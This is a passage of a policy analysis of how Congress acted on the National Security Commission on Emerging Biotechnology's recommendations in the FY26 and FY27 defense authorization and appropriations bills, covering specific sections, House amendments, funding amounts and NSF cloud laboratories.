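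Section 851 applies to executive agencies generally, not just to the health and national security agencies in the Commission's recommendation 2.5b. But it may cover less of each company's business. A drugmaker could apparently keep using a listed supplier for work unrelated to its federal contracts and grants, while the Commission's recommendation, read literally, would have barred it from using the supplier at all.

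Morrison Foerster expected the possible loss of federal money to be large enough to force companies to comply, a much stronger effect than BioCentury predicted. If OMB's list leaves out the large Chinese manufacturers that American drug companies rely on, the ban will have little effect on the dependence that worried the Commission.

### The FY27 House and Senate bills

The House passed its FY27 defense bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 in July 2026. It had passed the FY26 act by a much wider margin, 312 to 112, but the two votes are not fully comparable because the FY26 vote was on a compromise between the chambers.

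The House bill mainly promotes biotechnology. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists ten provisions in the committee's version, half of them pilot programs. Section 221 would have the Pentagon award prizes for biotechnology research, development and commercialization. Section 223 would authorize a pilot of manufacturing equipment that troops could take into the field. Other pilots would test cloud laboratories, disease monitoring at military bases, and a biological coating that makes uniforms resist fire and water.

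Section 1822 would make biotechnology and biomanufacturing eligible for the Industrial Base Fund, which supports defense suppliers. Section 867 of the FY26 act had already widened the range of agreements the fund can use. Adding biotechnology to an existing fund is less ambitious than creating the Independence Investment Fund the Commission wanted, but easier, since the Pentagon already knows how to run the existing fund.

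The Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, focuses more on security. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists only two provisions in the bill itself. Under section 882, the Pentagon would prohibit certain organizations it works with from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. This would add limits on sharing information to the BIOSECURE Act's restrictions on what the government and its contractors buy from such companies. Section 882 could deter harmless scientific exchanges if the Pentagon defines "sensitive" too broadly.

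Section 1654 would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Pentagon could not buy models that were inconsistent with the framework. This would give developers who want military contracts a reason to follow it, but it would not stop them from selling inconsistent models to other buyers.

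Neither Senate provision has a counterpart among the House's ten. The two committees agree mostly on report instructions, including briefings on shelf-stable blood and attention to biochemical sensors. The more substantial measures therefore depend on negotiators accepting provisions that only one chamber proposed. That is possible, since the Biotechnology Management Office began as a Senate-only provision in 2025.

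### The thirteen House amendments

House members also submitted thirteen Commission-backed amendments to H.R. 8800, seven from Republicans and six from Democrats. The Commission matched twelve of them to numbered recommendations.

| Amendment | Measure | Submitted by | Who would act | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | Biodefense Diplomacy Enhancement Act | Self (TX) | State Department | 6.1e, 6.2b |
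| 430 | SCALE Biology Act | McClain Delaney (MD) | NIST | 4.1b |
| 447 | America's Living Library Act | Bice (OK) | Interior Department | 4.1c |
| 451 | Biomanufacturing Excellence Act | Bice (OK) | New public-private center | 2.3b |
| 466 | NBIA | Bice (OK) | White House and agencies | 1.1a, 1.2a, 2.1a, 6.2a |
| 535 | Bioindustrial Scale-Up for Supply Chains and Energy Resiliency Act | Baird (IN) | Energy Department | 2.3a |
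| 554 | Bio-SCALE Act | Baird (IN) | Commerce Department | 2.3a |
| 733 | Biotechnology for All High School Students Act | McBride (DE) | National Science Foundation | 5.2b |
| 845 | Disclosure of foreign supply chain vulnerabilities | Houlahan (PA) | Public companies | 2.5a |
| 1102 | Independence Investment Fund Act | Sessions (TX) | Treasury | 2.2a |
| 1232 | Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act | Khanna (CA) | CISA | 2.4a |
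| 1233 | Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act | Khanna (CA) | CISA | 2.4a |
| 1234 | Agriculture and National Security Act | Khanna (CA) | Agriculture Department | None |

None of the thirteen measures is mainly the Pentagon's responsibility. Their sponsors were trying to use the defense bill to bypass the other committees, which are often reluctant to allow this. The biodefense diplomacy measure had an advantage because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved it.

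Bice had already offered NBIA text for the FY26 bill, but it did not become part of the final act (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, 2025). The version published in June 2026 would add new sections, numbered in the 10400s, to an existing law (House Rules Committee, 2026). Those numbers fit the engineering biology part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Bice may therefore have been trying to build the Initiative into that act, which could reduce the overlap between the two.

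Submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The House Rules Committee proposes which amendments members may consider, and for the FY26 bill it allowed only those printed in its report or grouped into larger packages. NSCEB lists the thirteen FY27 amendments only as submitted, so it is uncertain which of them members were allowed to consider, or whether the House adopted any.

Some evidence suggests that three of them failed. None of the Commission's headlines up to November 4, 2026, announced a House vote for the NBIA, which would have been major news. Members also proposed the two critical infrastructure measures again in September, which they would have had less reason to do if the House had already adopted them. But legislators sometimes introduce a bill when similar text is already advancing in another. Representative Joe Neguse, for example, introduced H.R. 6664, on the Biotechnology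 Management Office, the day after the House passed the FY26 act that created the office.

### Where the FY27 act stands

The defense bill stalled in the Senate in July 2026, and the chambers had apparently not completed a final version by early December. A late finish would be normal. Lewis-Burke's *Defense Policy Update* noted in 2025 that the final text had appeared near the end of the calendar year for six years running, and the FY26 compromise came out eleven days before the President signed it. Congress has until January 3, 2027, to finish this bill. If the House again uses a closed rule, members will not be able to restore on the floor any of the thirteen amendments that negotiators leave out.

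## Appropriations and the bills that depend on money

The Commission asked for about $3 billion a year, and there is no sign that Congress has provided close to that. An exact comparison is impossible because federal budgets list money by agency and account, not by technology. Some apparent biotechnology funding is relabeled existing spending, and many of the provisions the Commission counts provide no money.

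### Fiscal year 2026

Congress passed the FY26 spending laws late and in pieces. The law that covers agriculture ended a six-week shutdown on November 12, 2025. The law for science, commerce and energy followed on January 23, 2026. The law for defense and health came on February 3, after another short lapse in funding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The science budgets left little room for a large new program. The National Science Foundation (NSF) received $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before, according to CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). NIST received $1.85 billion for all its work, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Commission requested more than that for one year.

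Counting existing programs can make the biotechnology total look bigger. In its budget request for the year, NSF listed biofoundries (shared laboratories for engineering organisms) among its investments in biological data for AI, but it had made its first biofoundry awards in the summer of 2024, before the Commission published its report. Senate appropriators proposed $1.5 billion for ARPA-H, an agency that funds ambitious medical research, according to FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025). That matched the previous year's amount, so it would not be new money either.

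The FY26 science law also came with instructions on biotechnology that did not originate with the Commission. House and Senate appropriators directed the White House science office, OSTP, to write a plan for research on RNA modifications, which are chemical changes to RNA molecules. They also encouraged NIST to develop standards for the field. The passages appear in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), which gives no dollar amount for either task.

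Congress can provide money quickly for something it considers urgent. In the statement accompanying the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, defense negotiators provided $500 million for the companies and factories that make solid rocket motors. By comparison, the Commission wanted about $1.2 billion for defense biotechnology over five years.

### What House appropriators proposed for 2027

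By June 24, 2026, the House Appropriations Committee had approved 11 of its 12 spending bills for FY27, and the full House had passed two, including the agriculture bill, as Kuo (2026), in *Washington Update*, reported. NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process* lists 38 provisions from the committee's bills and reports, not counting defense. Only four of the 38 entries include dollar amounts:

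| Purpose | Amount | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots for more unannounced inspections abroad | $10 million | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | Up to $6 million | NIST |
| Measurement tools for plant-based, fermented and cultivated proteins | $5 million | NIST's partners |
| Research on biomass feedstocks, and a national user facility | At least $30 million | Energy Department |
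| Work on algae | $30 million | Energy Department |

The last two rows come from a single entry. The amounts total about $81 million, less than 3 percent of what the Commission wanted each year. Not all of it is new money, since the feedstock facility already exists.

The proposed cuts are much larger. The committee approved its commerce and science bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would cut NSF's budget by 20 percent, or about $1.75 billion, to $7 billion. That is more than 20 times the $81 million, although the cut would affect every field of science that NSF supports. The President had asked for just under $4 billion.

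Most of the other entries are instructions. House appropriators directed OMB to report how much each agency spends on biotechnology, and where regulation of biotechnology products overlaps, leaves gaps or is ambiguous. This may be the most useful instruction on the list, because the report would give Congress the spending total it now lacks. OMB would also do part of the work that the NBIA would give to the NBCO, without needing a new office.

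The committee was more cautious about the NBIA itself. It gave OSTP 120 days to report on the resources needed to establish a National Biotechnology Initiative in the Executive Office of the President, although the NBIA would authorize $35 million for the same fiscal year.

The health instructions are the weakest. In eight of the 11 entries, the committee encourages or urges an agency to act, including the request to the National Institutes of Health about linking biomedical datasets. In another, it only notes legislative efforts to collect genetic data from public lands. In the two firmest entries, it directs officials to assess emergency medical stockpiles against biological threats involving AI, and to brief Congress on flexible clinical trials.

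Other committee instructions would prepare for programs that Congress has not yet created. The National Park Service would brief appropriators on its biological data, and the committee encouraged the Smithsonian to estimate the cost of a pilot for storing samples from public lands. The briefing and the estimate would help Congress plan the collection proposed in America's Living Library Act but would not fund it.

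The defense bill is more likely to contain new money. NSCEB reported in August that the House committee had included "budget adds" (money beyond the President's request) for key biotechnology programs, but it gave no amounts. In FY26, the Pentagon could spend such increases only on the purposes Congress listed, and had to award them competitively or give them to programs that had previously won competitive awards. If the FY27 law has the same rule, officials could not simply move the biotechnology money to something else.

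### Whether report language has the weight of law

In its list of FY27 provisions, NSCEB repeats its claim that report language has the weight of law once a bill leaves committee. The FY26 laws show this claim is wrong about the timing as well as the legal force.

Section 4 of the FY26 science law gives the final explanatory statement the same effect as a statement from a House-Senate conference committee. Negotiators wrote in the statement that the earlier House and Senate committee reports carried equal weight and that agencies should comply with them unless the statement or the act said otherwise. The FY26 law covering agriculture has a similar section for its own statement (GovInfo). The committee instructions therefore got their authority from the final agreement, months after the bills had left committee.

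Negotiators can also remove that standing. In the FY26 defense statement, they replaced both committees' directives on munitions with new reporting requirements, and they could do the same to any of the FY27 biotechnology instructions.

NSCEB's view of how agencies behave is closer to the truth. FABBS wrote that agencies take careful note of report language even when Congress passes only a stopgap. An instruction with a dollar amount has more force than a general request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar amount in a committee report as a separate program for certain budget-control rules. An agency would find it harder to ignore "up to $6 million" for screening standards than encouragement to study datasets.

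NSCEB's list includes, under report language, a ban on the FDA considering data from clinical trial sites in certain countries when companies seek permission to test new drugs. Such a ban would normally have to be in the bill itself to bind the agency.

### The Senate texts and the stopgap

The Senate Appropriations Committee's documents from November 2026 give biotechnology less prominence. The opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists quantum information science, AI, and weather and climate research as priorities, along with "other strategic fields". The main priorities in its *Defense, 2027* include munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding. These summaries show what the committee wanted to emphasize, and the detailed text could still include smaller biotechnology items.

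Biotechnology depends on NSF, and the Senate committee proposed targeted investments in the agency's core research and in its technology directorate, which leads the cloud laboratory program. These investments could help biotechnology more than most of the House instructions would, particularly if negotiators also reject the House cut to NSF.

None of the 12 FY27 appropriations bills had become law by the end of November. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested extending funding through March 31, 2027, while some Democrats preferred February.

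The current stopgap, which President Trump signed on September 2, bars agencies from starting new programs unless Congress makes an exception, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains. If Congress extends the same rules to March 31, agencies will spend half the fiscal year unable to start most new biotechnology programs, even if Congress authorizes them.

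### Five bills that need money

Some of the Commission's larger ideas have their own bills. The Commission describes the five below without giving funding amounts or mentioning any committee votes. Even if Congress added them to the FY27 NDAA, as some House members proposed, appropriators would normally still decide the funding.

The **Independence Investment Fund Act** (H.R. 6412) would set up a fund at the Treasury to buy shares in technology companies that strengthen national and economic security, with biotechnology as a priority. At a Senate hearing in the summer of 2026, Michelle Rozo, the Commission's vice chair, recommended about $1 billion in strategic capital to make new technologies less risky for investors. According to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026), Rozo also told senators that multinational companies had signed more than 150 licensing deals with Chinese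 biotechnology firms the previous year, worth over $135 billion.

Those deals suggest that plenty of private money is available for promising biotechnology, and that much of it is going to China. A public fund could help American startups that are too risky or too slow for private investors. But it could also lose money on bad companies, or invest in good ones that would have found private backers anyway.

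A company that raises enough capital may still lack customers. Kevin Outterson of Boston University told senators that 11 small companies had brought an FDA-approved antibiotic to market in the past decade, and that all nine that had been selling one for a meaningful length of time had gone bankrupt or suffered something equivalent. Companies like these may need a government promise to buy their product more than they need another investor.

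Two bills from Representative James Baird, Republican of Indiana, would help companies that can make a product in the laboratory but have not shown that they can make it in large tanks. A startup often cannot afford to build a plant to find out. The **Bioindustrial Scale-Up for Supply Chains and Energy Resiliency Act** (H.R. 7936) would have the Energy Department establish at least two facilities for testing production at that scale. The **Bio-SCALE Act** (H.R. 8918) would have the Commerce Department establish at least three nonprofit facilities, open to companies making any product except medicines.

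The Energy Department bill has broader support, with seven House sponsors from both parties, while NSCEB's August newsletter lists two for the Commerce bill. House appropriators also gave the Energy Department bill some help in their FY27 energy report, which directed the department to support research and development that would improve and create scale-up facilities. NSCEB lists no dollar amount for that instruction, and the department could satisfy it by upgrading existing sites.

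Congress may not need both bills, especially since the Pentagon has its own manufacturing network. The sponsors would require the new facilities to coordinate with the Pentagon's, which should reduce duplication. But running five more facilities would cost money every year, and one that lost its funding after two years would do little for a company halfway through its tests.

The other two bills would depend on NIST. Under the **Biomanufacturing Excellence Act** (H.R. 6089 and S. 3188), NIST would hold a competition to choose who would set up a national center for better ways of making medicines, which would also train workers. Senator Chris Coons introduced the Senate version on November 18, 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee the same day. congress.wiki's *Biomanufacturing Excellence Act of 2025* lists no later progress.

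The **SCALE Biology Act** (H.R. 8981), on biological measurement, is probably the easiest of the five to carry out in part without a new law, because NIST already works on standards. The $11 million that House appropriators proposed for screening standards and protein measurement would pay for two narrow parts of that work.

But the House bill would cut NIST's funding by $160 million, to about $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). The $1 billion probably refers to NIST's main research account, which received about $1.2 billion in FY26. Either way, Congress would be giving the agency new duties while cutting its budget by far more than the $11 million.

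### The cloud laboratories

NSF started a network of cloud laboratories, one of the Commission's recommendations, without waiting for a new law. In 2025, it invited proposals for up to six awards totaling up to $100 million and warned that the program depended on future appropriations. By the summer of 2026, it had chosen 20 teams.

The $400 million that NSF advertised combines $380 million from NSF over four years with more than $20 million from the Astera Institute, a science philanthropy. NSF's share works out to $4.75 million a year for each team, close to the original limit of $5 million, so the program grew because NSF made more awards rather than larger ones.

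NSF does not say which account pays for the awards. Its technology directorate leads the program and had already included cloud laboratories in its FY26 budget plans, so the money probably comes from NSF's regular appropriations. In that case, the awards would be new support for these laboratories but would not add to the federal science budget.

It is also hard to say how much credit the Commission deserves. In the 2025 call, NSF did not mention the Commission and said the program carried out a priority of the White House AI Action Plan. NSF credited both the plan and the Commission when it announced the awards. The laboratories will also work on metals, electronics and other materials, so only part of the $380 million is for biotechnology.

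The program fits a larger White House effort, the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to speed up science. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* also announced up to $100 million for datasets suited to AI across science and engineering. This is close to the Commission's idea of treating biological data as a strategic resource, although biology will share the money with other fields. NSF also encouraged researchers applying to its existing programs to align their proposals with the mission's goals, which changes the focus of its spending without increasing the total.

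The laboratories still depend on Congress for money in later years. The President's FY27 request would give NSF's technology directorate $350 million, down from $618 million in FY25. If the directorate alone had to pay for the laboratories, their average cost of $95 million a year would take more than a quarter of the requested amount.
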